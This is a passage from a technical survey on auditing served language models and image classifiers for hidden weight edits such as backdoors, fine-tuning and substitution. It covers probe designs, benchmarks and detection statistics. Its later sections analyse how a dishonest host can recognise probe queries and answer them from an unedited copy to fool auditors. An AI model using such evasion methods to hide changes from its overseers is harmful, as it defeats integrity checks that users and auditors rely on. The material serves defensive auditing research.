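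When the output has low entropy, the model nearly always returns its most likely token, so the owner can add that token to the prompt and optimise for the next one. On LoRA backdoors, using more of the reply raised a single probe's detection rate from 42.3% with one token to 56.2% with two and 68.9% with three, but each extra token requires another full round of optimisation.

### The false-alarm bound

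Hu and colleagues justify the entropy penalty with a bound on how often an intact model returns something other than its favourite token. They claim that the probability is at most $H/\log V$. Take a prompt on which one token has 90% of the probability and another has 10%. The entropy is

$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.325$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\ln V$ is 10.8 and the claimed bound is 0.03, but the true probability is 0.1, more than three times as high.

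The proof uses the wrong worst case. For a given entropy, the favourite token is least likely when the remaining probability is concentrated on a few tokens. The proof assumes this happens when the remainder is spread evenly over the vocabulary. An even spread is actually the best case, because it adds so much entropy that a very small remainder is enough to reach the given entropy.

A correct bound is easy to derive. No token has a higher probability than the favourite's $p^*$, so $-\log p_y$ is at least $-\log p^*$ for every token. Entropy is the average of $-\log p_y$, which gives $H \ge -\log p^*$ and therefore

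$$\Pr(\text{another token}) = 1 - p^* \le 1 - e^{-H}$$

For the 90–10 prompt, this gives 0.28. Low entropy still means stable replies, so the penalty makes sense, but it guarantees much less than the paper claims. The error doesn't affect the measured false-alarm rates, because Rules E and P don't count every token other than the most likely one as evidence of an edit.

A second guarantee is that any sufficiently large edit makes the favourite token less likely. It fails because Hu and colleagues assume that the edit points directly against the gradient of that token's probability. An edit that points along the gradient makes the token more likely.

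### Comparing ESF with RESF

ESF appears to need one reply per probe, while RESF may need up to 100, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable. With five probes, a tester would send five requests for ESF and as many as 500 for RESF. Even so, ESF's single-probe rate is higher in 25 of the 40 combinations of model and edit, including all ten that involve LoRA. This doesn't establish that ESF's probes are better, because the papers used separately trained edited models and ESF's rates also depend on how the host samples. That would require running both sets of probes on the same edited models with the same number of replies.

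## Measuring sensitivity and comparing kinds of probe

Most papers on probes, including those on ESF and RESF, use their own edited models and budgets, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable. Researchers also measure an input's sensitivity in at least six ways, and each leaves out something a tester needs to know.

### Six measures

The *logit shift* is how far an edit moves the logits on a given input. Whether the answer changes depends on how much the edit shifts the gap between the leading answers relative to the original gap, not on the size of the logit shift alone.

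*KL divergence* ignores a shift that moves every logit equally, because it compares probabilities. If $p$ is the reference model's distribution and $q$ the edited model's,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For a small edit, a black-box tester who samples tokens from that distribution needs at least about $3.9/D$ replies for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. That is about 260,000 replies at a divergence of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, Tanveer's average for the Phi-2 backdoor, and 280 at 0.014, the smallest value for the refusal edits by Arditi and colleagues. But an average over prompts hides the few prompts on which the edit has a large effect, and researchers usually compute the divergence at a temperature of 1. In the earlier example of two tied tokens, lowering the temperature to 0.01 cut the replies needed from about 314,000 to 35.

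The *flip rate* is the share of probe and edited-model pairs in which the top label or token changes. It matches what a black-box tester sees. It doesn't count shifts that almost change the answer, and it depends heavily on which edits are tested, since adding a few severely pruned models raises the flip rate of every kind of input.

*Excess sensitivity* is a probe's flip rate minus that of ordinary inputs under the same edits, which corrects for edits that are easy to notice anyway. This difference doesn't determine how many inputs a probe saves. Increases from 1% to 21% and from 60% to 80% are both gains of 20 points, but for a 95% chance of at least one flip, the first cuts the number of inputs needed from 299 to 13 and the second from 4 to 2.

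The *detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate* is the share of edited models that a test flags when its threshold allows, for example, 5% false alarms on an unedited model. This measure comes closest to what a tester wants, but a 5% rate that may be acceptable for a single audit would produce 438 false alarms a year in an hourly check. Some papers instead report the *AUC* (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test of an edited model scores higher than a randomly chosen test of the original. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If both sets of scores follow normal curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to detecting only 57% of edits at a 5% false-positive rate and 30% at 1%.

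The last measure is the number of queries or tokens a test uses. Published figures often leave out the search for probes, which can take over a thousand requests to find border inputs or several minutes of data-centre computing to optimise each prompt.

### Flip rates on the same edited models

Hoque and colleagues tested five kinds of probe and ordinary images on the same edited image classifiers. They combined three network designs with three datasets (small photographs, road signs and ImageNet) to get nine classifiers, then made 30 edited copies of each, five for each of six kinds of edit. They tried 500 probes of each kind and 500 ordinary images on every copy, which gives 135,000 tests for each kind of input.

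| Input | Flip rate | Excess sensitivity | Inputs for a 95% chance of a flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary image | 7.1% | – | 41 |
| SSF | 13.0% | 5.9 points | 22 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 13.7 points | 13 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 22.3 points | 9 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 38.7 points | 5 |
| SDBF | 49.4% | 42.3 points | 5 |

The last column uses the earlier formula $c = 1 - (1-p)^s$, which assumes that flips are independent. By this measure, the two methods that look for nearly tied labels need about an eighth as many inputs as a test using ordinary images.

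The edits were mostly light. Hoque and colleagues stopped last-layer fine-tuning as soon as a probe prediction changed, or after 5,000 steps. In the bit-flip attack, they changed at most five bits and favoured those that altered the fewest predictions. The backdoors had to work on 90% of triggered images. The heavier edits were quantisation to between 8 and 4 bits and pruning of 5% to 40% of the weights.

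SDBF's probes detected last-layer fine-tuning much less often here than in *SDBF*'s own tests, probably because the stopping rule for fine-tuning produces barely visible edits.

### What the pooled rates hide

The rates for each kind of edit, in percent, look very different from the averages:

| Edit | Ordinary | SSF | MiSentry | PublicCheck | IBSF | SDBF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
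| Last-layer fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 2.46 | 15.47 | 21.36 |
| Attack on chosen inputs | 0.86 | 18.88 | 4.48 | 5.61 | 13.19 | 18.95 |
| Backdoor | 6.44 | 30.61 | 38.71 | 49.76 | 76.25 | 79.42 |
| Bit flips | 2.33 | 0.03 | 10.02 | 25.74 | 47.24 | 48.01 |
| Quantisation | 21.09 | 18.76 | 43.02 | 51.72 | 61.04 | 66.39 |
| Pruning | 11.61 | 9.68 | 28.06 | 40.84 | 61.39 | 62.04 |

SSF's pooled rate is almost twice that of ordinary images, but the whole advantage comes from backdoors and attacks on chosen inputs. To have a 95% chance of noticing the bit flips, a tester would need about 10,000 SSF probes or 128 ordinary images. For last-layer fine-tuning, the tester would need about 30,000 SSF probes or 1,247 ordinary images. These results may reflect the released SSF code more than the published formula.

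The average flip rate for ordinary images, 7.1%, overstates how well they detect edits other than quantisation and pruning, which account for more than three quarters of the flips. A tester worried only about the other four kinds of edit should expect a flip rate of 2.5%, and would need 120 ordinary images instead of 41, or six SDBF probes instead of five.

The number of inputs calculated from a pooled rate is also generally too low. Suppose one edit flips 98% of probes and another flips none. Based on the average of 49%, five probes should miss an edit about 3% of the time, but they would always miss the second edit and so miss half of the edits overall. In the results above, when the chance of detection is calculated for each of the six kinds of edit and then averaged, 41 ordinary images detect an edit 66% of the time, not the 95% calculated from the pooled rate. They detect last-layer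 fine-tuning only 9% of the time. Five SDBF probes detect an edit 88% of the time on average, and 65% of the time when it is an attack on chosen inputs.

Even the rate for a single kind of edit is an average over five edits and nine networks. Quantisation to 8 bits and to 4 bits count as the same kind, although 8-bit quantisation presumably changes far fewer labels. To decide how many probes to send, a tester needs the rate for the hardest to detect of the edits that matter to them.

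### How much an unchanged model varies

Early work on image classifiers, such as *TamperNN*, ruled out false positives by assuming that the original model is deterministic. That assumption fails for most served language models, as the Feynman example showed. A tester therefore has to measure how often the unedited model gives different outputs for the same input, and compare every other figure with that rate.

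The disagreement can be large. *BlockLock* (2026), which proposes a way to make served models repeatable, sent the same request several times alongside different companion requests. On a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, split across two processors, all pairs of runs agreed when the server handled the request alone. With ordinary batching, agreement fell to 72.4% in batches of two, 43.6% in batches of four and 21.8% in batches of eight. A pair counts as agreeing only if every output token matches, so tests that read only the first token should show much less variation.

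Differences in hardware can also change a model's replies. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested identical models on three types of processor, always taking the most likely token. Without correction, between 31% and 100% of problems got a different reply on at least one pair of processors. Where two replies first diverged, the median gap between the top two tokens was 0.125, the same bfloat16 rounding step as in the earlier example of "know" and "have". With LayerCast, which calculates in higher precision, the median gap was below 0.0001.

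A single greedy reply to a border input, or to another probe with a narrow margin, can't distinguish a weight edit from a change of processor if the edit shifts the margin by less than the change of processor does.

Suppose each of five probes changes its answer 5% of the time when nobody has edited the model. If one changed answer raises the alarm, the tester gets a false alarm 23% of the time. Requiring two changed answers cuts this to 2.3%, but it also cuts detection from 97% to 80% when an edit changes each probe's answer 49.4% of the time. A tester who ignored the 5% baseline would report a detection rate of 97%.

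The tester also has to decide which differences to ignore. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat both 32-bit and 16-bit copies of a model as faithful, and flag a service only if its replies differ from both. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that their test can reject a service that runs the right model but overrides the requested configuration, such as the system prompt or the sampling settings. The size of this effect varied a lot between models.

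### Comparing samples of replies

Model equality testing, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, builds this baseline into the test. The tester collects replies to the same set of prompts from a trusted copy and from the service, then measures how similar replies are within each set and between the two. Their similarity score, $k$, counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. With $y$ for replies from the trusted copy and $\tilde y$ for replies from the service, the test statistic is

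$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(\tilde y, \tilde y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, \tilde y)]$$

If two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average and two from different sources match at only 10, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4, before scaling. If both sources have the same distribution, the statistic is zero on average. To find how large it can get by chance, the tester draws two samples from the trusted copy, calculates the statistic and repeats this 1,000 times.

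The test used ordinary prompts that asked the model to continue snippets of Wikipedia in five languages. With 25 prompts and about ten 50-token replies to each, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several quantised and watermarked copies, at a false-positive rate of 5%. It detected 16-bit copies much less often than the others.

It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, or 42 training steps, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were encyclopedia text. The result counts against any general claim that ordinary prompts miss small edits. But the fine-tuning didn't include a penalty for changing other answers, which an attacker hiding a backdoor would probably add.

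Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. The choice of ordinary prompts affected the results. Fireworks' version of Llama-3.1 8B passed on the Wikipedia snippets but failed on coding problems and general instructions, while Groq's failed only on coding problems. A comparison that uses only one set of ordinary prompts may therefore make specially built probes look better than they are.

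Miao and colleagues use cheaper, ordinary prompts that ask the model to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the counts identify them. An audit uses five such prompts and 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. It detected substitutions at a high rate across 240 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute. But whole substitutions are much easier to detect than small weight edits, so these rates are little evidence of how well the audit would detect the edits that TinyChange, described below, was designed for.

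Their way of combining prompts would suit small edits too. They turn each prompt's p-value into $\tan((0.5 - p)\pi)$, average the results and convert the average back to a p-value. If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005. A simple average would be 0.4, which would hide the change that the one prompt revealed.

### Log-probability tracking

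The log-probability study by Chauvin and colleagues provides the strongest evidence against the need for special probes. It uses the single letter "x" as an unoptimised prompt. The tester requests one token of output, ignores which token the model picks, and records the log probabilities that the service returns for the top candidates.

After ten requests to the model on one date and ten on another, the tester averages each candidate's log probability within each group. If a candidate is missing from one reply's list, the test gives it the lowest value on that list. With $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ for the two averages of candidate $i$, and $m$ candidates in all, the statistic is

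$$S = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|$$

A *permutation test* then checks whether $S$ is larger than noise alone would make it. The test pools the 20 replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates $S$. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one. The noise in the replies sets the threshold, so the method needs no separate model of how the server's replies vary.

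In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the top logit to 1.9 changes the three log probabilities by 0.035, 0.065 and 0.065, so $S$ is 0.055. If each log probability varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging ten requests on each side gives an $S$ of about 0.018 on average for an unchanged model, so ten would probably be enough to detect the edit. A tester who could only count how often the first token appeared would need about 3,400 replies at a temperature of 1.

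Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts and found that the choice made little difference. The longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about one point over the prompt "x". On their benchmark, reading the output more precisely mattered far more than finding a better input.

### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange because earlier papers tested methods on a few edited models that were often easy to detect. It makes 58 edited copies of a language model:

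- 10 by full fine-tuning, with 1 to 512 steps, doubling each time
- 10 by LoRA fine-tuning, with the same numbers of steps
- 22 by pruning, which remove between 1/1,024 of the weights and all of them, choosing either the smallest weights or random ones
- 16 by adding random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation between 2⁻¹⁵ and 1

The fine-tuning is the light kind described earlier, on real conversations with GPT-4. The first version applied these edits to five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, producing 290 edited copies. A later version, by Chauvin and colleagues for the B3IT paper, used nine models and wider ranges of edits, with up to 4,096 fine-tuning steps, pruning of as few as one weight in a million, and noise as small as 2⁻³⁰. In 16-bit storage, rounding removes noise that small from nearly all weights, so some of those copies may be practically identical to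 the original.

The log-probability study compared its method with model equality testing and MMLU-ALG, which uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares the share of correct answers on each. The B3IT paper added border inputs to the comparison and tried the older methods at a temperature of zero.

| Method | Input | What the tester reads | AUC | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
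| *First version, five models* | | | | |
| Log-probability tracking | "x" | log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 100 algebra questions | right or wrong | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 Wikipedia snippets | 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |
| *Later version, nine models* | | | | |
| B3IT | 5 border inputs | first token | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing, temperature 0 | Wikipedia snippets | short replies | 0.61 | about $2.20 |
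| Model equality testing, temperature 0 | Wikipedia snippets | short replies | 0.88 | $67 |

The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable because the models and edits differ. The B3IT paper ran log-probability tracking on the later version too, and B3IT came close to matching it.

The costs aren't comparable either, because the $0.14 covers one log-probability reply an hour, while the $2.20 covers a complete B3IT check of 15 replies every hour. A complete log-probability check every hour, with ten new replies, would cost about $1.40. The claim that log-probability tracking is 1,000 times cheaper holds against the two methods in the first half of the table, which Chauvin and colleagues priced the same way.

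The overall AUC, like the average flip rate, is pooled, and it includes models with all their weights removed, which any method should detect. The 95% intervals for log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and MMLU-ALG (0.802 to 0.944) overlap a lot, so the averages are weak evidence that one is better. The difference is clearer for small edits. On pruned models, model equality testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half of the weights were removed. MMLU-ALG reached it with one in 16 removed, and log-probability tracking with one in 1,024 or fewer.

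The log-probability study reports reliable detection of a single step of full fine-tuning, and B3IT reached an AUC of 0.87 on the same task. If the scores are normally distributed, this AUC corresponds to detecting about half of such edits at a 5% false-positive rate. LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less, was hard for every method to detect in the first version.

Surprisingly, algebra questions did better than model equality testing in the first version, probably because of temperature. MMLU-ALG used a temperature of 0.1, and a small model often gives similar probabilities to the top answer letters on a question it can't solve, so some of the questions probably acted as border inputs. Model equality testing used a temperature of 1, where sampling noise hides a small edit. In the later version, the best of the older methods was model equality testing at a temperature of zero,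 which supports this explanation.

MMLU-ALG also compares answers question by question. Total scores are much less informative. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), tampered deployments scored 99.9% on a test of tool use, against 100% for clean ones, and 27.6% on school mathematics, against 27.7%. Five of the six kinds of tampering did not change the weights, but in another test, replacing one model with a different one of similar size also left the score at 100%.

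The benchmark's baseline may make the sensitive methods look better than they would on a commercial service. Chauvin and colleagues imitated a busy server by mixing their test prompts with 48 random requests, which captures the noise from batching. But they ran everything on one type of processor, and a commercial service may send successive requests to different types.

Their live monitoring used a much stricter rule than their benchmark. Besides the threshold of 12 standard deviations, $S$ had to exceed 1.0, about 18 times its value in the example above. This was reasonable, because a 5% false-positive rate over 43 endpoint-years of hourly checks would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms. But the strict rule also means the 37 changes they found were large, and nobody has shown that the method can detect a single fine-tuning step on a commercial service.

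### What the interface returns

Whether an edit goes undetected on ordinary prompts depends mostly on which outputs the tester can see. In the earlier example, an edit moved a logit by 0.02 on an ordinary prompt, and a tester who saw only sampled tokens needed about 105,000 replies to detect it. On the same prompt, a tester who saw log probabilities that vary by 0.05 between requests would need about 170 replies from each model.

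Even the Phi-2 backdoor could be detected with about 1,600 replies from each model, since its average divergence on ordinary prompts matches a log-probability shift of about 0.005 on a two-way tie. This works only if the noise averages out. If the service and the trusted copy run on different processors, their outputs may differ by a constant offset that more replies can't remove, and an offset of 0.005 would look exactly like the edit. Comparing a service with its own past avoids this offset only while the hardware stays the same.

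Testers have much less need for special probes when an interface returns log probabilities, but only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that replied in 2025 returned them. The others returned only text, so testing them requires inputs with a narrow margin, such as the border inputs that Chauvin and colleagues found on 78% of the endpoints they searched.

In the later version of TinyChange, 105 to 1,182 of 20,000 very short prompts (0.5% to 5.9%) were border inputs, depending on the model. In the B3IT tests, requesting ten replies to each of five border inputs detected more edits than requesting 50 replies to one.

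### A comparison that is still missing

For language models, no published study appears to have tested natural prompts, random tokens, border inputs and optimised probes on the same edited models. The B3IT paper covers natural prompts and border inputs but not optimised probes. Bai and colleagues tested optimised prompts but not border inputs, which nobody had yet proposed for this purpose. The image study by Hoque and colleagues comes closest to such a comparison, but it covers only labels and has no equivalent of log probabilities.

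Random strings of the same length are an important baseline in such a comparison. They would test the earlier suggestion that ESF's prompts work partly because they are strange, rather than because the search made them sensitive. If random strings detected nearly as many edits, the hours of optimisation would be hard to justify.

A sound comparison would allow all four kinds of input the same total number of tokens, including those used to search for probes. It would test each kind through three interfaces: text at the lowest temperature, text at a temperature of 1, and log probabilities. Probe designers should not see the edits used for testing, since a method such as MiSentry could otherwise be fitted to those edits.

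The unedited model must be run through the same procedure on different processors and at different batch sizes. Some of these runs would set the threshold for a false-positive rate of, for example, 1%, and others would check that the rate holds. This matters most for the border inputs, because their outputs are the most likely to flip without any edit.

Testers should try several sizes of each kind of edit and report the detection rate for each, including the worst. The number of edited models limits what the results can show, however many probes the testers send. If a method detects all ten edited copies, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Hoque and colleagues made 45 copies of each kind, and detecting all 45 would lower that limit to 6%.

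TinyChange doesn't include two kinds of edit. One is a backdoor trained to leave the model's ordinary answers unchanged, where the average over random directions is least reliable. The other is safety weakening. The benchmark's fine-tuning uses ordinary conversations, so its scores don't show whether a method would detect that a model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, ran model equality testing with two standard sets of harmful requests among its prompts. But the researchers didn't know what the resellers were running, so their results can't give a detection rate for weakened refusals. They also warn that passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful, since the test covers only the samples it evaluated.

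For safety weakening, the comparison needs harmful requests as a fifth kind of input. They are probably hard to beat when an edit removes most refusals, as Arditi and colleagues' edit to Qwen 7B did, because three requests would usually reveal the change. Detecting a slight weakening can take hundreds, as shown earlier. A few border inputs might reveal the same slight weakening with far fewer queries, or they might miss it because it barely affects single-token prompts. No published experiment has tested this.

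## When a sensitive probe gives itself away

The detection rates so far assume that the host runs a probe through the served model like any other request. A dishonest host could instead keep a copy of the original model and use it to answer requests that look like probes, while everyone else gets the edited model. The tester would then see the expected answers. Hoque and colleagues studied this strategy for image classifiers that return only a label.

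The threat model Wang and colleagues set out in 2022 includes a provider that trains a classifier to pick out test queries and changes the results before returning them, so they required test queries to be indistinguishable from normal ones. In a test of ESF, Bai and colleagues gave an attacker half of the probes to train on. Single-probe detection fell to zero on those probes but only slightly on the other half. Keeping some probes secret therefore protects against a host that memorises probes, but not against one that has learned what such probes look like in general.

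Fairness audits have a similar weakness. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a provider may need to change only a few answers to hide unfair treatment from an auditor. The paper's auditor already knows the true answers to some queries from another source, so altering any of those answers exposes the provider. This doesn't help an integrity tester, because a filtering host answers the probes correctly and gives altered answers to everyone else.

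Filtering also lets the host keep most of what it gains from the edit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) mentions a cruder trick, in which the host randomly mixes answers from the right and wrong models. Using the original for half of all requests would halve every probe's flip rate, but the host would also give up half of its gain. If a filter mistakes 1% of ordinary requests for probes, the host runs the original on only that 1% of them, and those customers still get a good answer.

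To check whether an input is a probe, the detectors that Hoque and colleagues built must run it through the model once. If that has to be the original model, a host that swapped in a cheaper one to save money would save nothing by running the check. A host that planted a backdoor would probably accept the extra expense.

### The sensitivity–detectability theorem

Hoque and colleagues prove that sensitive probes are always recognisable to some degree. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that an edit, drawn at random from some collection $T$ of edits, changes the model's label for input $x$. The excess sensitivity is the average of $s$ over probes minus its average over ordinary inputs:

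$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{F}[s(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{G}[s(x)]$$

Here $F$ is the distribution of probes and $G$ the distribution of ordinary inputs. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{TV}(F, G) \ge |\Delta|, \qquad \mathrm{BA} \ge \frac{1 + |\Delta|}{2}$$

TV is the total variation distance. B3IT uses it to compare replies, and here it compares two sources of inputs. BA is the *balanced accuracy* of the best possible classifier. It averages the share of probes the classifier recognises and the share of ordinary inputs it lets through, so guessing gives 50%.

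The proof is short. Write $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ for the probabilities of $x$ under the two distributions. For any function $h$ with values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_F[h] - \mathbb{E}_G[h] = \sum_x h(x)\,(f(x) - g(x)) \le \sum_{x:\,f(x) > g(x)} (f(x) - g(x)) = \mathrm{TV}(F, G)$$

The inequality holds because the sum on the right drops only terms that are zero or negative, and replaces $h$ by 1 in the others. Since $s$ is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so setting $h = s$ gives the first claim. If $\Delta$ is negative, the same argument works with $F$ and $G$ swapped.

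The second claim follows from the classifier that flags every input with $f(x) > g(x)$. The share of probes it flags exceeds the share of ordinary inputs it flags by exactly TV, so its balanced accuracy is $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$.

SDBF has the largest excess of the five methods that Hoque and colleagues tested, at 0.423, so some classifier can recognise its probes with a balanced accuracy of at least 71%. A host could reach that figure by making an edited copy of the model, running each request through both the copy and the original, and flagging the request if the labels differ. On average this flags 49.4% of SDBF probes and 7.1% of ordinary images, which gives a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.494 − 0.071)/2, or 71.1%. The copy must differ from the edited model that the host is serving, because otherwise the host would replace every changed answer, including the ones the edit was meant to produce.

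The theorem holds for any collection $T$, so the host can choose the edits that best expose the probes. With backdoored copies alone, SDBF's excess is 73 points and the guaranteed accuracy rises to 86%. The proof also doesn't depend on images, so for a language model, $s$ could be the probability that an edit changes the most likely first token.

The theorem also limits how sensitive a well-hidden probe can be. If the owner wants no host to exceed 55% accuracy in telling probes from ordinary inputs, the total variation distance between the two can be at most 0.1, so probes can flip at most 10 percentage points more often than ordinary inputs. Last-layer fine-tuning flips only 0.24% of ordinary images, so a 95% chance of at least one flip takes 1,247 of them. With probes that flipped 10.24% of the time, 28 would be enough. The gain is smaller for edits that ordinary images reveal more often.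 At the pooled rate of 7.1%, the same 10 points would cut the number from 41 to 16.

### How often a host recognises the probes

Hoque and colleagues trained detectors on examples of probes and ordinary images for the same nine classifiers they used to measure flip rates, then tested the detectors on probes from separate runs. The table gives the percentage of probes that the detectors recognised in three settings. In the first, the host knows which method the tester uses. In the second, it knows only that the method is one of the five. In the third, it has never seen probes made by the tester's method.

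| Method | Method known | One of five | Method never seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBSF | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| SDBF | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SSF | 99.8 | 100 | 98.0 |
| PublicCheck | 98.1 | 98.7 | 54.4 |
| MiSentry | 96.1 | 90.8 | 65.7 |

The detectors rarely flagged ordinary images. When the host knew the method, they flagged at most 0.1% for the first three methods, 1.0% for PublicCheck and 4.8% for MiSentry. In the other two settings, they flagged between 3% and 4%.

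IBSF, SDBF and SSF apparently leave similar traces, since a detector trained on any one of them recognised at least 95% of the probes from the other two. Detectors trained only on other methods were much less reliable at recognising probes from PublicCheck and MiSentry. They recognised between 84% and 94% of PublicCheck's probes on road signs, but fewer than 17% on ImageNet. For MiSentry, the share ranged from under 2% to 100%, depending on the network and the dataset.

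Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only the secret key, here the particular set of probes. The first column is therefore the fairest test of a published method. The last column is closer to what a tester could expect from a new, unpublished method.

### What filtering does to the number of queries

Only a probe that gets past the filter and changes label can expose an edit. If the filter recognises a share $d$ of the probes, the edit flips a share $S$, and the two are independent, the tester sees a flip with probability $(1 - d)S$. For MiSentry, this is 3.93% × 20.8% = 0.82%. The measured rate was lower, 0.61%, because the filter caught the most sensitive probes more often than the others.

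Hoque and colleagues then calculated how many queries a tester would need for a 95% chance of seeing ten flips if the host knows the method.

| Input | Gets past the filter | Flip rate after filtering | Queries for ten flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary image | 98.8% | 7.01% | 221 |
| MiSentry | 3.93% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
| PublicCheck | 1.89% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| IBSF | 0.11% | 0.016% | 96,400 |
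| SSF | 0.22% | 0.010% | 151,400 |
| SDBF | 0% | at most 0.0022% | at least 708,000 |

With filtering, the two methods that otherwise needed the fewest queries, IBSF and SDBF, are among the worst. Ten flips is a strict standard, but the comparison also holds for a single flip, where a tester would need about 42 ordinary images or 493 MiSentry probes.

The largest numbers in the table are rough. Each method's 135,000 tests used only 4,500 different probes, and only five IBSF probes and ten SSF probes got past the filter. No SDBF probe did, and the figure of 708,000 treats the 135,000 tests as independent. If only the probes are independent, up to 0.07% of them could get through at 95% confidence. If those flipped as often as the rest, about 48,000 queries would be enough, which is still more than 200 times as many as with ordinary images.

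Probes kept their advantage over ordinary images when the host's detector was poorly matched to them. A detector trained only on MiSentry probes recognised 24.9% of PublicCheck probes. Against this detector, the tester needed 66 queries for ten flips, about a third as many as with ordinary images. Hoque and colleagues chose this pairing because it was the worst for the host, and they expect better detectors to narrow the gap.

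The advantage may be more common than that single pairing suggests. If the host has trained on the four other methods, as in the last column of the earlier table, and recognition and flipping are independent, PublicCheck would need roughly 115 queries for ten flips, about half as many as ordinary images. MiSentry would need roughly 217, about the same as ordinary images. The true numbers are probably higher because the detectors tend to catch the most sensitive probes.

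Pooling the edits also hides how poorly ordinary images detect some of them. For last-layer fine-tuning alone, a tester would need about 6,600 ordinary images to see ten flips. With the detector that PublicCheck's probes do worst against, the tester would need about 850 of those probes, if recognition and flipping are independent. For edits that change few outputs, an unrecognised probe therefore has a larger advantage than it does in the pooled figures, and falling back on ordinary inputs takes many more queries.

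### Sensitivity or side effects of the search

The theorem does not explain most of these results. SSF has the smallest excess sensitivity, at 5.9 points, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of only 52.9%. Yet a host that knows the method recognises 99.8% of SSF's probes. Hoque and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from side effects of how the search makes the images, rather than from sensitivity.

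He and colleagues call SSF's probes "human unnoticeable", and a person may well see nothing odd in them. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test, which a probe passed only if its perceptual distance from each of a few ordinary images of the same class was below the average distance between such images. About 25% of PublicCheck's candidates passed, but only 1% of SSF's. PublicCheck discards the candidates that fail, yet a host that knows the method still recognises 98.1% of the rest. Looking natural therefore doesn't hide a probe from a detector that also has access to the model's response to the image.

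A probe's excess sensitivity can't be hidden, because the theorem applies to every way of making probes. The side effects of a particular search might be avoidable, and a version of SSF without them could be almost undetectable. But the experiments may understate the risk of detection, because the detectors ignored the time of each query and the history of the account that sent it, both of which a real host could use.

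### Attempts to hide image probes

MiSentry hides its probes by limiting the entropy of the model's output, and Hoque and colleagues varied the width of the allowed entropy range for one ImageNet classifier. The last column multiplies the share of probes the detector misses by the flip rate, treating the two as independent.

| Entropy range, in percentiles of ordinary images | Recognised | Flip rate | Flips the tester would see |
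| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 100 | 95.0% | 26.8% | 1.3% |
| 10 to 90 (default) | 91.0% | 24.0% | 2.2% |
| 40 to 60 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 4.9% |

Hoque and colleagues rightly stress that a tighter range reduces sensitivity. Under filtering, though, the tighter range is worthwhile because it more than triples the number of flips that reach the tester. The resulting rate is still below the 7% average for ordinary images across all nine classifiers.

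They also designed their own method, MAZE, which adds two restrictions. The activations inside the network must stay close to those of ordinary images, and the margin must be larger than the smallest tenth of ordinary margins. Within these limits, MAZE searches much as MiSentry does, with a collection of edited copies.

A host that knew the method recognised 60.5% of MAZE's probes, a far smaller share than for any other method. The rate was this low partly because MAZE found no acceptable change for 26.2% of the probes and sent the original image instead. Of the remaining probes, the host recognised 76.4%.

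The modified images flipped 7.19% of the time, compared with 7.095% for ordinary images. Hoque and colleagues calculate that a tester would need 216 modified images for ten flips, slightly fewer than with ordinary images, but their calculation leaves out filtering. If the host recognises 76.4% of the modified images, the flip rate falls to about 1.7% and the tester needs more than 900. MAZE is therefore worse than sending ordinary images when the host knows the method.

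MAZE is weak evidence that hidden probes can't be sensitive. The probes were recognised about 55 points more often than ordinary images were flagged. The theorem would allow an excess that large, but MAZE's was 0.1 points. The margin rule probably explains much of the small excess, since it excludes the near-ties that flip most easily, and a different design might do better.

Real images that happen to lie near a decision boundary could also serve as probes, without the side effects of a search. The model would still be uncertain about more of them than of ordinary requests, and a host could answer every uncertain request from the original model. If only a few percent of ordinary requests are that uncertain, the host would rarely need to run the original model for ordinary traffic.

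### Attempts to hide prompts

Optimised prompts are even easier to spot, because they are strings of unrelated tokens. The usual measure is *perplexity*, or how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/20 on average (the geometric mean), the perplexity is 20. Bai and colleagues (ESF) and Hu and colleagues (RESF) measured perplexity with Qwen2.5-0.5B.

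| Prompt | ESF | RESF |
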